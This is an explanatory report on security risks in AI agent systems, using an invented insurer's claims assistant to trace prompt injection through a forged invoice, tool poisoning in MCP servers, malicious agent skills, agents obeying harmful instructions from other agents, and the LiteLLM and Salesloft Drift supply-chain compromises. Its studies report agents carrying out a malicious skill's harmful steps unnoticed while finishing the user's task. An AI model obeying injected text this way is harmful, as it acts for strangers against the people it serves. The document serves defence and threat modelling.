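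The danger grows when the text crosses a trust boundary, because one party's system then acts on text that another party wrote. It can also do so long after the text was written. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and identified 284 distinct attacks on AI agents. Of the 34 that worked by poisoning an agent's memory or retrieval database, 31 took effect only when the agent later retrieved the poisoned text. If the insurer adds past invoices to its database, an instruction in one of them could lie unused for months and then affect another customer's claim. Monitoring the assistant on the day of the upload would not reveal the instruction.

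### The confused deputy

The second half of the problem long predates language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from the computing company Tymshare. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. One customer named the company's billing file, in that same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

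The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. It carried out the customer's request using a permission it held for another purpose. Engineers now call any trusted program that an outsider can misuse this way a confused deputy.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which combines the name of a resource with permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply permission to write to the billing file along with its name, and didn't have that permission. This works because a compiler can keep two permissions separate. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it can't reliably tell whose request it is carrying out.

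### From an invoice to a payment

The forged invoice with a hidden payment instruction involves both problems. Its text crosses five boundaries on its way to the money.

| Crossing | What the receiver checks | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant to document-processing company | The file opens and contains no known malware | Whether the text is honest |
| Document-processing company to application | The reply is from the right company and in the right format | Whether the text contains instructions |
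| Application to company P's model, through the gateway | The insurer's account may use the model | Which parts of the prompt the insurer wrote |
| Model back to application | The payment request is in the right format | What led the model to request it |
| Application to payments server | The insurer's credential is valid | Whether the claim is genuine |

The injection succeeds at the third crossing, where the insurer's instructions and the stranger's text are combined into one prompt. The confused deputy problem occurs at the last crossing, where the application uses the insurer's authority to carry out the stranger's request. The guardrail can't stop the payment, however accurate it is, because it checks the draft answer after the payment has gone out.

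*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes harm from a combination of authorised actions as typical of attacks on agents. Chu also offers a proof that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack at another. The proof depends on dividing the system into layers with separate trust boundaries, but real controls are less cleanly separated. For example, a check on the destination account can stop a payment that hidden instructions were meant to cause, even though it cannot detect the instructions themselves.

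David C recommends putting effort into controls of that kind, which use ordinary code to limit what the system can do. He also endorses a rule from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A claimant can request a payment but not approve it, so a model that has just read the claimant's invoice shouldn't be able to approve it either. The model could propose an amount, while the insurer's own code takes the bank account from the policy record and enforces a limit. A hidden instruction might still inflate a small claim up to that limit, but it couldn't redirect the money to another account.

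### What researchers have found in tool servers

Most data on tool servers concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools that Anthropic released in November 2024. In 2025, Hasan and colleagues analysed 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning in 5.5%, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). In tool poisoning, the tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model.

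*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is a census of the public MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them and used a scanner to search it for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness. Hand checks of sampled warnings confirmed 30 of 42 about servers open to the network without proper access controls, but only 7 of 42 about code that might let an attacker run commands. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimated that about 7.6% of the servers had a serious weakness, usually missing access controls.

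About 0.5% had a confused-deputy weakness called token passthrough, in which a server uses the caller's credential to contact another service. The server's actions then appear in that service's records as the caller's.

Kraishan found no tool poisoning. This may differ from the earlier 5.5% because the servers and detection methods were different. The scanner would miss disguised instructions, but the result is still good evidence that crude poisoning is rare in the official registry.

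A less familiar problem is that a server's registry entry can change after customers install it. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most had only rewritten the description, but 370 had moved to a different host, and the protocol doesn't notify existing customers of the move. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but a customer can't distinguish a routine move from a hostile takeover. The registry also keeps no version history for the tools themselves, so a change in what a tool does may leave no trace there. The number of stars users had given a server had almost no correlation with its number of weaknesses, so popularity was little help in choosing a safe one.

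In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested live MCP servers because source code doesn't show how an operator has configured a running server. Padilla searched 11 public sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 MCP servers on the internet and tested 414, finding 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Some let an outsider send commands to a database or reach a cloud's internal services. Of the tested servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, the usual standard for letting one service act on a user's behalf, although some of these may have had another kind of login or been public on purpose. Of 464 servers confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

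The insurer buys its tool servers from established companies, and neither study measures how secure such servers are. The findings on change are more relevant to the insurer. The application can record each server's address and tool descriptions when the insurer approves them, and stop if either changes.

### Shared skills

Agents can also load skills, which are packages of written instructions for a particular job, often with small programs included. An employee of the insurer might install one for reading plumbers' invoices. Skills that run on a user's own computer usually have all of that user's permissions.

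Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries. They used pattern matching, with help from a language model, to flag 4,287 as suspicious, then ran each one in an isolated environment with fake credentials and watched what it did. They reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. A single actor produced 54.1% of the malicious skills, mostly by imitating known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

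Each test run lasted at most a minute, so the tests would have missed any skill that waited longer to act, and the initial filter must have missed some too. Estimates also depend heavily on what researchers count. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which 301 of 541 expert-labelled skills had at least one risk, such as taking an important action without asking a person. A badly designed skill differs from a malicious one, although an attacker may be able to exploit either.

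Few people seem to inspect skills before using them. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied the public skill registry for the AI agent OpenClaw, which grew from 33,399 to 65,175 skills in 91 days. Nearly 78% of the skills had no stars and no comments. Of those with readable text, 85% mentioned a sensitive capability such as network access or running commands, often for legitimate reasons.

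Three automated scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had assessed. Two security specialists then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The scanners flagged between 22% and 61% of those the specialists thought deserved review. These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could recover, so they may not hold for the whole registry.

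An agent may also fail to detect a malicious component while working on a task. In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang and colleagues gave agents 91 ordinary tasks with a malicious skill installed and 50 with a harmless one. The agents often finished the user's task while carrying out the skill's harmful steps as if they were part of the normal procedure, so a user who looked only at the finished work would have seen nothing wrong.

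### Trust between agents

A tool server may itself contain an agent, so it matters whether models are less careful with requests from other models. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models that could run commands on a computer would install a harmful program.

| Source of the harmful instruction | Models that complied |
|---|---|
| The user's own prompt | 17 of 18 |
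| A poisoned document in the retrieval database | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 |

The researchers concluded that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. That may be right, but at most four of the 18 models had resisted either of the other routes, so the evidence for a special weakness towards agents comes from very few models. The models also date from July 2025. The experiment shows more clearly that a model that refuses in one setting may not refuse in another.

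In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents played repeated puzzle games in which they could pay a coin to check a partner's answer, and a wrong answer they hadn't checked could be fatal. They checked a partner with a perfect record far less often than one with no history, but a single early mistake largely prevented this drop in checking. Adjusting checks to a partner's record is sensible when errors are honest, but an attacker can exploit it by behaving well at first, as one malicious relay did for its first 50 requests.

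Someone can divide misuse among several providers so that none of them sees all of it. Similarly, Truong-Le and colleagues note that messages between agents can look harmless separately but cause harm together.

### When several providers are safer than one

Splitting a system into components can also protect it. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of components makes the system robust against many single attacks. A model that rewrites incoming questions may disrupt a carefully worded jailbreak, and an attacker confined to one isolated component can see and control little of the rest. In one of their tests, a guardrail model blocked 63% of the harmful requests that a small language model had failed to refuse.

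Narrow permissions limit the damage even when an attack gets through. Zhuang and colleagues point out that a skill designed to delete a project's files will fail if the agent can only read them. A thief who broke into the insurer's payments company would find bank details but no medical reports. If one company ran all eight components, a single break-in might expose all the data.

Such limits matter because other defences are unreliable. Truong-Le and colleagues found 278 cases in which researchers had tested a particular safeguard against a specific attack. They rated the protection as strong in only 32 (11.5%). Most proposed safeguards try to prevent or detect attacks, while about one in ten tries to contain them.

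A rough calculation shows how narrow the permissions must be. Suppose that a single provider has a 2% yearly chance of a break-in that causes 100 units of damage, for an expected loss of 2 units a year. Eight separate providers, each with the same 2% chance, have an expected loss of

0.02 × (D₁ + D₂ + … + D₈)

where each D is the damage from a break-in at one provider. The eight are safer on average only if their damages add up to less than 100, or 12.5 each. At 25 each, the expected loss would double to 4 units, though a total loss in one incident would still be much less likely than with the single provider.

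The insurer's present design probably fails this test. Cloud A runs the application, which handles every document and holds the payments credential, so a break-in there alone could cause close to 100 units of damage. To pass, the other seven providers would have to add almost nothing. If specialists are harder to break into than a general provider, with a 1% chance each, the eight damages could total up to 200 units and the design would still pass.

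Several providers are therefore likely to be safer than one under these conditions:

- Each component has only the data and permissions its job requires, and a credential stolen from one doesn't work on the others.
- Serious actions need approval from two components that don't share a cloud, a key or a software package.
- The application treats text from every provider as untrusted, and it withholds serious actions when a check fails or doesn't respond.
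- The insurer can cut off one provider quickly while the rest keep running.

These conditions have drawbacks. Withholding payments whenever a check is unavailable makes outages more disruptive. An extra safeguard can also block the wrong action. In a case Willison described in August 2026, a safety filter let an agent start a malicious process and then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. Willison prefers to isolate the agent by running it in a sandbox, restricting its network access, and keeping passwords and keys out of its reach.

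Someone also has to maintain the separation, which with eight providers means replacing eight sets of credentials, reading eight contracts and following eight streams of security notices. A small insurer that can't keep up may leave old keys active and permissions too broad, in which case it could be safer with one competent provider.

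## How one compromised package or key spreads

Old keys and broad permissions are especially dangerous in the gateway, which holds every model provider's key and handles every prompt. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) calls the keys in such gateways the most valuable in a company's AI systems.

Many gateways can reach more than models. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, can also manage agents' access to tools, so it may store the tool servers' credentials. If the gateway runs on a rented cloud machine, that machine usually has a role, which is a set of permissions that programs on the machine can use. A broad role might let an intruder in the gateway read stored documents or start new machines at the owner's expense.

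### Working out the blast radius

The insurer can work out a component's blast radius by following its stored credentials and permissions:

R₀ = the compromised component

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ plus everything that the credentials found in Rₙ open

It repeats the second step until nothing new appears. The repetition matters because one key often opens a place where other keys are stored.

Suppose the insurer's gateway runs on a machine at cloud A. In one design, the insurer keeps all the assistant's credentials in the gateway's database, replaces them once a year, and gives the machine a broad role. In the other, the gateway gets only two tokens, one for company P's model and one for the backup model at cloud B. Each token lasts an hour and permits only model requests. The application keeps the other credentials in a store that the gateway can't read.

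| What an attacker in the gateway can reach | One shared store, yearly keys | Separate, one-hour keys |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Everything that passes through | Everything that passes through |
| Primary and backup models | Until the insurer replaces the keys | For up to an hour after losing control of the gateway |
| Retrieval database | Can read and rewrite policy documents | No direct access |
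| Guardrail and document reader | Can use the insurer's accounts | No direct access |
| Payments server | Can send money | No key, but can alter the model's payment requests |
| Application hosting at cloud A | Stored files and the application itself | No access beyond the gateway's machine |
| Components reached, including the gateway | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

If a key that expires after a year is stolen at a random moment, it remains valid for another six months on average. A stolen one-hour token remains valid for an average of 30 minutes. Short lifetimes help most against a thief who copies the credentials once and leaves, because an attacker who still controls the gateway can collect each new token as it arrives.

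Counting credentials misses some of the risk, as the payments row shows. The gateway passes company P's replies to the application, so an attacker who controls the gateway could change the account number in a payment request, just as a dishonest relay could. Even with separate keys, the application would then use its own valid credential to send the money. A program outside the gateway can prevent this by checking the destination account.

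A compromise and an outage at the same provider can also affect different components. An outage at cloud B can stop both the backup model and the guardrail, but the insurer's key to cloud B opens only the insurer's account there, so its theft wouldn't expose the guardrail vendor's account.

Credentials can also end up in places not meant to store them. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a fault that could copy customers' API keys into logs in readable form when a custom guardrail returned the whole request. The insurer therefore needs to check logs and backups for credentials too.

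### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Later that month, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM itself. They had started with Trivy, a scanner that developers use to look for security flaws in their software.

On 19 March, the attackers changed version labels in a Trivy repository so that they pointed to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests code and turns it into a release. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give three reasons why the malicious scanner could do so much damage there:

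- LiteLLM had not fixed the exact version of Trivy, so the pipeline fetched the malicious one.
- All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read information meant for other steps.
- That environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases.

The scanner didn't need any of those passwords. With them, the attackers could bypass the pipeline and upload their own versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. They published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out that LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean, so a customer who inspected only the source would have found nothing wrong.

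The malicious versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets from the computers that ran them, and sent them to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's. Version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. Stolen credentials can let attackers publish more malicious packages, which steal more credentials. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that also reached a scanner from the security company Checkmarx and, on 27 March, the Python package telnyx.

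A bug in the malware led to its discovery; without the bug, it might have gone unnoticed for longer. The malware in version 1.82.8 kept starting copies of itself until the computer ran out of memory, and a user called McMahon traced the problem to LiteLLM. FutureSearch, which first reported the malware to PyPI, disclosed it publicly 72 minutes after the first symptom.

Whether customers received the malware depended largely on how they installed LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the official Docker image, a ready-to-run package of the gateway and its required software, specified exact package versions and was safe. Customers who installed the newest version from PyPI during the attack were at risk, as were people who had never chosen LiteLLM but used a package that depended on it. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 such packages on PyPI, 88% of which allowed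 the malicious versions.

If the insurer's document-processing provider had installed such a package, the malware might have stolen the credentials the provider used to collect the insurer's documents. A bill of materials can help a company find such indirect dependencies, but the insurer would need the provider's as well as its own.

### How long the March versions were available

LiteLLM said the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch put it at 46 minutes and counted 47,000 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

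PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI runs the registry, received the reports and imposed the quarantine. It recorded the first report at about 11:58 UTC, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine at about 13:11. The shorter estimates would put the quarantine at about 11:20 or 11:25, more than half an hour before the first report.

Most of the difference between the two download counts comes from the different lengths of time they cover. FutureSearch's count works out to about 1,000 downloads a minute and PyPI's to about 780. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, and concludes that 40% to 50% of installs automatically fetched the newest version.

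Neither count shows how many organisations had the malware. One company's build system can download the same package hundreds of times a day, while another might download it once and copy it to many machines.

### The figure of 2,500 organisations

*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) reported that the March releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. The security firm CloudSEK did the research, and another firm, Hudson Rock, supported its findings the next day, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data belonging to some of the world's biggest and most sensitive organizations leaked online*.

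The 2,500 figure is a reconstruction of how many organisations had credentials exposed, not a count of confirmed breaches. A stolen key may have expired or may open only a test system, or its owner may have replaced it before anyone tried it.

Attackers used some of the keys. The cloud security company Wiz saw them test stolen secrets, then explore victims' Amazon accounts and copy more data, according to Assured Intelligence (2026). In some cases they began exploring within 24 hours of the theft. Nearly five months after the attack, the researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some of the exposed keys still worked, so some organisations remained at risk long after PyPI had removed the package. The number of break-ins is unknown.

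### The key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. It separated the steps of its pipeline, adopted short-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI, and began signing its Docker images, but seven months later it published malware again.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the second compromise to 27 May 2026, when a configuration file in a public LiteLLM repository exposed the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. LiteLLM noticed quickly, removed the file from view and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key.

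On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used that key to enter the agent system. The system stored a token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, so that agents could propose changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, not to an account with limited access. It gave the attacker owner-level access to all of the company's repositories, and GitHub didn't require a second login step because the token counted as already verified.

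The attacker used this access to collect more credentials, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers, and then tried to make LiteLLM's release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. The restrictions on that system blocked the change at first, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off.

Normally, one engineer had to start a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

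Someone with the master key could therefore get into the experimental agent system, and from there reach the owner's token, the repositories, the engineers' tokens, the release system and finally customers' computers. A list of what the key opened directly would have included only the agent system.

An automatic expiry date would have disabled the master key even though nobody remembered to revoke it. With a 90-day limit, the key would have stopped working by 25 August at the latest, more than six weeks before the attacker used it.

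### What happened to users in October

The malicious version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00. The PyPI copy was unavailable from 13:23, about 1 hour and 43 minutes after it appeared. The Docker images were available for about 2 hours and 40 minutes, until 14:20, because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to them.

This time the official Docker images were unsafe. KIberblick reports that several general labels, including "latest", pointed to malicious images. If the insurer's gateway had restarted at noon UTC and fetched the image labelled "latest", it would have installed the malware without anyone choosing to update.

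*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the malware ran every time Python started. According to KIberblick, it took model providers' keys from the gateway's database and requested the credentials of the cloud machine's role. These are the two kinds of access that make a gateway valuable. Because the malware also installed a backdoor, removing LiteLLM was not enough to make an infected computer safe.

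Wiz estimated that users downloaded the package about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). About four and a half hours after the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the credentials gave access to. Wiz said this matched a pattern called LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI services on stolen accounts and leave the owners with the bill. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

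A one-hour token stolen soon after the release would probably have expired before those tests began, unless the attacker had used the backdoor to fetch a new one. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed version 1.107.0 on an internet-connected computer to replace every password and key that the computer could reach. The insurer should do this from a clean machine, so that the malware can't steal the replacements too.

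### Why the March fixes did not prevent it

The March fixes mostly protected publishing credentials from a compromised part of the pipeline. In October the attacker had authority over the pipeline itself.

| Fix after March | What it prevents | Why it failed in October |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environments for pipeline steps | A compromised scanner reading release passwords | The attacker entered through the owner's GitHub access |
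| Short-lived publishing credentials | A thief uploading packages later with a stolen password | The official pipeline used its own valid credentials |
| Signed Docker images | Someone passing off an image made elsewhere as official | The official pipeline signed the malicious image |

Wang's later account of the October incident shows that the controls the attacker defeated were not really independent, although LiteLLM's first account called them "multiple independent security controls". The owner's token let the attacker switch off the restrictions on the release system and obtain the two engineers' tokens, so both approvals could fail because of one compromised token.

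Someone with the owner's token could have removed the requirement to use the physical device, so the device would not have made the attack impossible. But removing the requirement would have left another conspicuous entry in the audit logs, and Wang believes the attacker used separate tokens to avoid such entries. Immediately alerting several people whenever anyone weakens a release rule would make this kind of attack harder to hide.

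LiteLLM's response was much broader than in March. It removed everyone from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account, and began replacing every token for its internal systems and outside vendors. It replaced its signing key on 23 October. It also completed a code review with the security company Trail of Bits, in a programme run in partnership with OpenAI, and says fixes from the review will follow.

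### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on a release proves that someone with access to the signing key signed exactly that file, and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the code is harmless, that it matches the public source, or that the company meant to release it. LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the October malware, so checking the signature would have falsely reassured a customer.

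Signatures would have been more useful in March, when the attackers uploaded those packages without using the official pipeline. If LiteLLM had already been publishing attestations, which are signed records of how a package was released, customers could have taken a missing attestation as a warning. PyPI recommends attestations for this reason, but they protect only people who check them.

In November LiteLLM switched from signing with a stored key to keyless signing, in which the signing service issues a short-lived certificate that identifies the workflow that produced the release. This leaves no long-lived key for a thief to copy and use elsewhere. The instructions for checking images in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), dated 4 December, list a workflow in LiteLLM's "project-releaser" repository as the expected signer.

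The October attacker changed LiteLLM's release repository, so a malicious release made the same way would probably pass the new check too. Keyless signing narrows the risk to people who can change or run the release workflow, so it helps only if LiteLLM controls that access well.

Comparing a release with the public source is a better test for this kind of attack than checking its signature. In March the malicious code was in the package but not in the source, and in October the pipeline fetched code from another repository. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with its source code and found that they matched. Doing this for every release takes more work than checking signatures, particularly for compiled code, where harmless differences in the build can change the file.

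A lock file records a cryptographic fingerprint of each package that a company has approved, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. The insurer would have avoided both malicious releases by keeping to an earlier locked version. But if an engineer had updated the lock file while a malicious version was available, the file would have recorded the malware's fingerprint as the approved one.

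### Salesloft Drift and stolen access tokens

Attackers can reach many companies through one supplier without altering any software. In August 2025 they did this through Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot for business websites. Many businesses that used Drift had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Drift held an access token for each connection, which let it read and update records without a person logging in.

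Google's threat researchers reported that attackers used tokens stolen from Drift to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August, potentially affecting more than 700 organisations. Salesloft later said that the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

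The attackers also searched the exported records for more credentials. Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support requests. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them. A stolen Drift token could therefore expose any system whose key someone had typed into a Salesforce record.

The attackers sent requests with valid tokens for an integration the victims had approved. The victims had not installed a malicious update, and the attack did not need malware to run on their computers. Comparing this case with the LiteLLM attacks shows which defences work only when an attack requires the customer to install something.

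| Customer's defence | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 | Salesloft Drift, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with an earlier version | Blocks the malware | Blocks the malware | No effect |
| Three-day wait before installing releases | Blocks the malware | Blocks the malware | No effect |
| Signature or attestation check | Could reveal the fake release, if official ones carry signatures | No effect | No effect |
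| Narrow permissions | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Limit the harm |
| Alerts on unusual use of credentials | Can reveal later misuse | Can reveal later misuse | Can reveal the data export |

The insurer's document-processing company might hold a similar token for collecting uploaded invoices. The insurer could limit the token to the files of one claim at a time, accept it only from that company's network addresses, and raise an alert if anyone uses it to download thousands of files. An attacker who controlled the company's servers could get around the address check, but the other two measures would still apply.

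### Attacks on exposed gateways

Attackers can also break directly into a gateway exposed to the internet. Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that Wiz scanned about 3,000 internet-facing LiteLLM gateways and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Wiz also found a flaw that let outsiders bypass the login for tool connections, and confirmed that it worked on hundreds of exposed gateways.

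Wiz found that an intruder who had logged in to a gateway could do more than run up the owner's AI bill. The intruder could misuse a feature for adding custom guardrails to run any program on the gateway's machine, and could then steal its cloud credentials. The machine's cloud permissions therefore matter even if the owner thinks of the gateway only as a way to reach models. Wiz examined gateways it could find on the internet, so its results don't show how common such weaknesses are on private networks.

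Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (August 2026) described three compromises of different kinds of AI systems, one of them a LiteLLM gateway. The attackers who compromised the gateway collected secrets from the running system and data from its database, installed software to mine cryptocurrency, and took steps to keep their access. Across the three compromises, the exposed systems offered attackers model providers' keys, database logins, customers' settings, computing power, and virtual keys, which a gateway issues to applications in place of the providers' real ones.

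Virtual keys are still worth using because they let a gateway limit what each application may do and cancel one key without affecting the others. But they don't protect the real keys from someone inside the gateway. Microsoft advises companies to list every AI management page that outsiders can reach, restrict administrators' access, and watch for gateways that start unexpected programs or read secrets.

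Three cases are too few to show how often such attacks succeed, but other evidence suggests that attackers are looking for gateways. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz ran decoy AI systems for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and on tool servers, including attempts to extract credentials from running systems.

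### When to install an update

The three-day wait would have protected the insurer from both malicious LiteLLM releases, since each disappeared within three hours, but it also delays security fixes. In April 2026 attackers exploited a serious flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. An operator who waited three days to install the fix would have left an exposed gateway open to attack for another day and a half after the attacks began.

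PyPI therefore recommends combining the wait with a way to install security fixes sooner. Two common updating tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default. LiteLLM has also introduced a private registry that gives organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before it publishes them, because a public fix can show attackers how to exploit the flaw. Those organisations can install the fixes earlier, but fewer outsiders can examine the code first.

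The insurer can make the choice easier by keeping its gateway off the public internet. Only its own application needs to call the gateway, and a few administrators can connect through a protected network. Most outsiders couldn't reach a newly disclosed flaw, so the insurer would have time to check the fix before installing it. The gateway's outgoing connections need limits too, because both LiteLLM attacks relied on malware sending stolen credentials to an unfamiliar server. If the gateway could connect only to company P, cloud B and the few other services it needs, such malware might still run, but it would have much more trouble sending the keys out.

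## Finding out what the system depends on

The insurer can safely limit its gateway's connections only if it has a complete list of the services the gateway needs. Contracts leave out free software, trial accounts and the suppliers' own suppliers. The insurer can build a fuller list by comparing its contracts and invoices with the addresses its machines connect to, the credentials it stores, and the settings in its code. An address with no matching contract may belong to a tool that an engineer added for a test. Plexal and GCSCC describe this kind of unofficial use as a blind spot for security teams.

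For each component, the insurer's staff then work through these steps:

1. Record the exact version, or note that the provider doesn't disclose one.
2. Name the company that runs the component and the employee responsible for it at the insurer.
3. Find out where it runs, down to the cloud and region.
4. List the credentials that give access to it and any credentials it holds.
5. List the data it receives.
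6. Ask which other companies the provider needs to deliver the service.
7. Find out who can change or withdraw the service, and with how much notice.

Each entry also needs a date and a note of where the insurer got the information. An entry such as "Runs on the company's own machines" could come from a contract, a salesperson's email or an assumption, and how much to trust it depends on which.

Sub-suppliers are usually the hardest to identify. EU data protection law helps, because a company that handles personal data for a customer needs the customer's written authorisation to pass the data to another processor. Many vendors get a general authorisation in their standard terms and publish a list of these "sub-processors" online. The guardrail vendor receives draft answers with customers' names in them, so its list should include cloud B. The insurer can also look up the internet address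 of the vendor's service and compare it with the address ranges that large clouds publish, but the address may belong to a company that only forwards the traffic.

### The claims assistant's dependency table

Here is the finished table for the invented insurer. Wherever the company under "Runs on" differs from the owner, the owner depends on it.

| Component and owner | Version | Runs on | Credential | Data received | Change or withdrawal |
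|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application hosting (cloud A) | Insurer's own release | Cloud A | Administrators' logins | Everything in the application | 12 months' notice |
| Gateway (insurer) | Locked release | Cloud A | Application's token | Every prompt and answer | Insurer decides |
| Primary model (company P) | Dated model name | Company P | Key in gateway | Full prompts | 60 days' notice of retirement, none of server changes |
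| Backup model (cloud B) | Dated model name | Cloud B | Key in gateway | Full prompts during outages | Cloud B or company Q can withdraw it |
| Retrieval database (database company) | Not disclosed | Database company | Key in application's store | Policy documents and questions | 90 days' notice |
| Guardrail model (specialist vendor) | Latest only | Cloud B | Key in application's store | Draft answers | Updates without notice |
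| Document reader (document company) | Interface version 3 | Document company | Key in application's store | Uploaded files | 30 days' notice |
| Payments server (payments company) | Interface version 2 | Payments company | Key in application's store | Bank details and amounts | Can suspend at once for suspected fraud |

If the insurer sorts the table by where each component runs, the backup model and the guardrail appear together under cloud B. The insurer has separate contracts for them, and neither contract mentions the other. It should then ask which region of cloud B each component uses.

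If the backup model and the guardrail share a region, moving the backup model would help only when the insurer lets unchecked answers through and company P's model fails at the same time as cloud B. If the insurer withholds unchecked answers, it would do better to ask the vendor to run the guardrail in a second cloud, or to keep a simpler filter of its own for outages of cloud B.

The version column also shows that the insurer can't keep the guardrail on one version, so the results of a guardrail test may be out of date the next day.

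### Bills of materials in SPDX and CycloneDX

A table that staff update by hand soon goes out of date. Software engineers have a machine-readable alternative, the software bill of materials (SBOM). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines it as a nested inventory of the elements that make up an application. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. An entry can give a package's name, version, supplier, licence and cryptographic fingerprint, and the other packages it depends on. When someone discovers a malicious release, as happened with LiteLLM, a company with current SBOMs can search all its systems for that version at once.

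Both formats now have fields for AI. SPDX 3.0 has sections for models and datasets, with fields for training, limitations, safety risks and the use of sensitive personal data. CycloneDX treats a model as a type of component and attaches a model card, a structured summary of its purpose, training data, performance and limits. CycloneDX can also list outside services, along with their addresses, the data they receive and whether calls to them cross a trust boundary.

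Most people produce these documents with a generator. For ordinary software, the generator reads the source code, the finished package or the lock file. For a public model, it can convert the information on the model's Hugging Face page into the format's fields. It cannot inspect company P's model, because only company P has the files.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for AI systems. The list covers the document itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The section on the whole system includes data flows and the interfaces of external services, so the insurer could record its guardrail and tool servers there. An author without access to a model's weights file should write "unknown" for its fingerprint, as the insurer would have to do for both its models. The group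 considered adding a field for how much a system can decide on its own, but left it out for now.

### How complete and accurate they are

Generators often disagree even about ordinary software. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three popular generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. For each project, they generated a fresh lock file and measured what share of its packages each tool found.

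| Generator | JavaScript packages found | Rust packages found |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |
| cdxgen | 98.72% to 99.91% | 99.34% to 100% |

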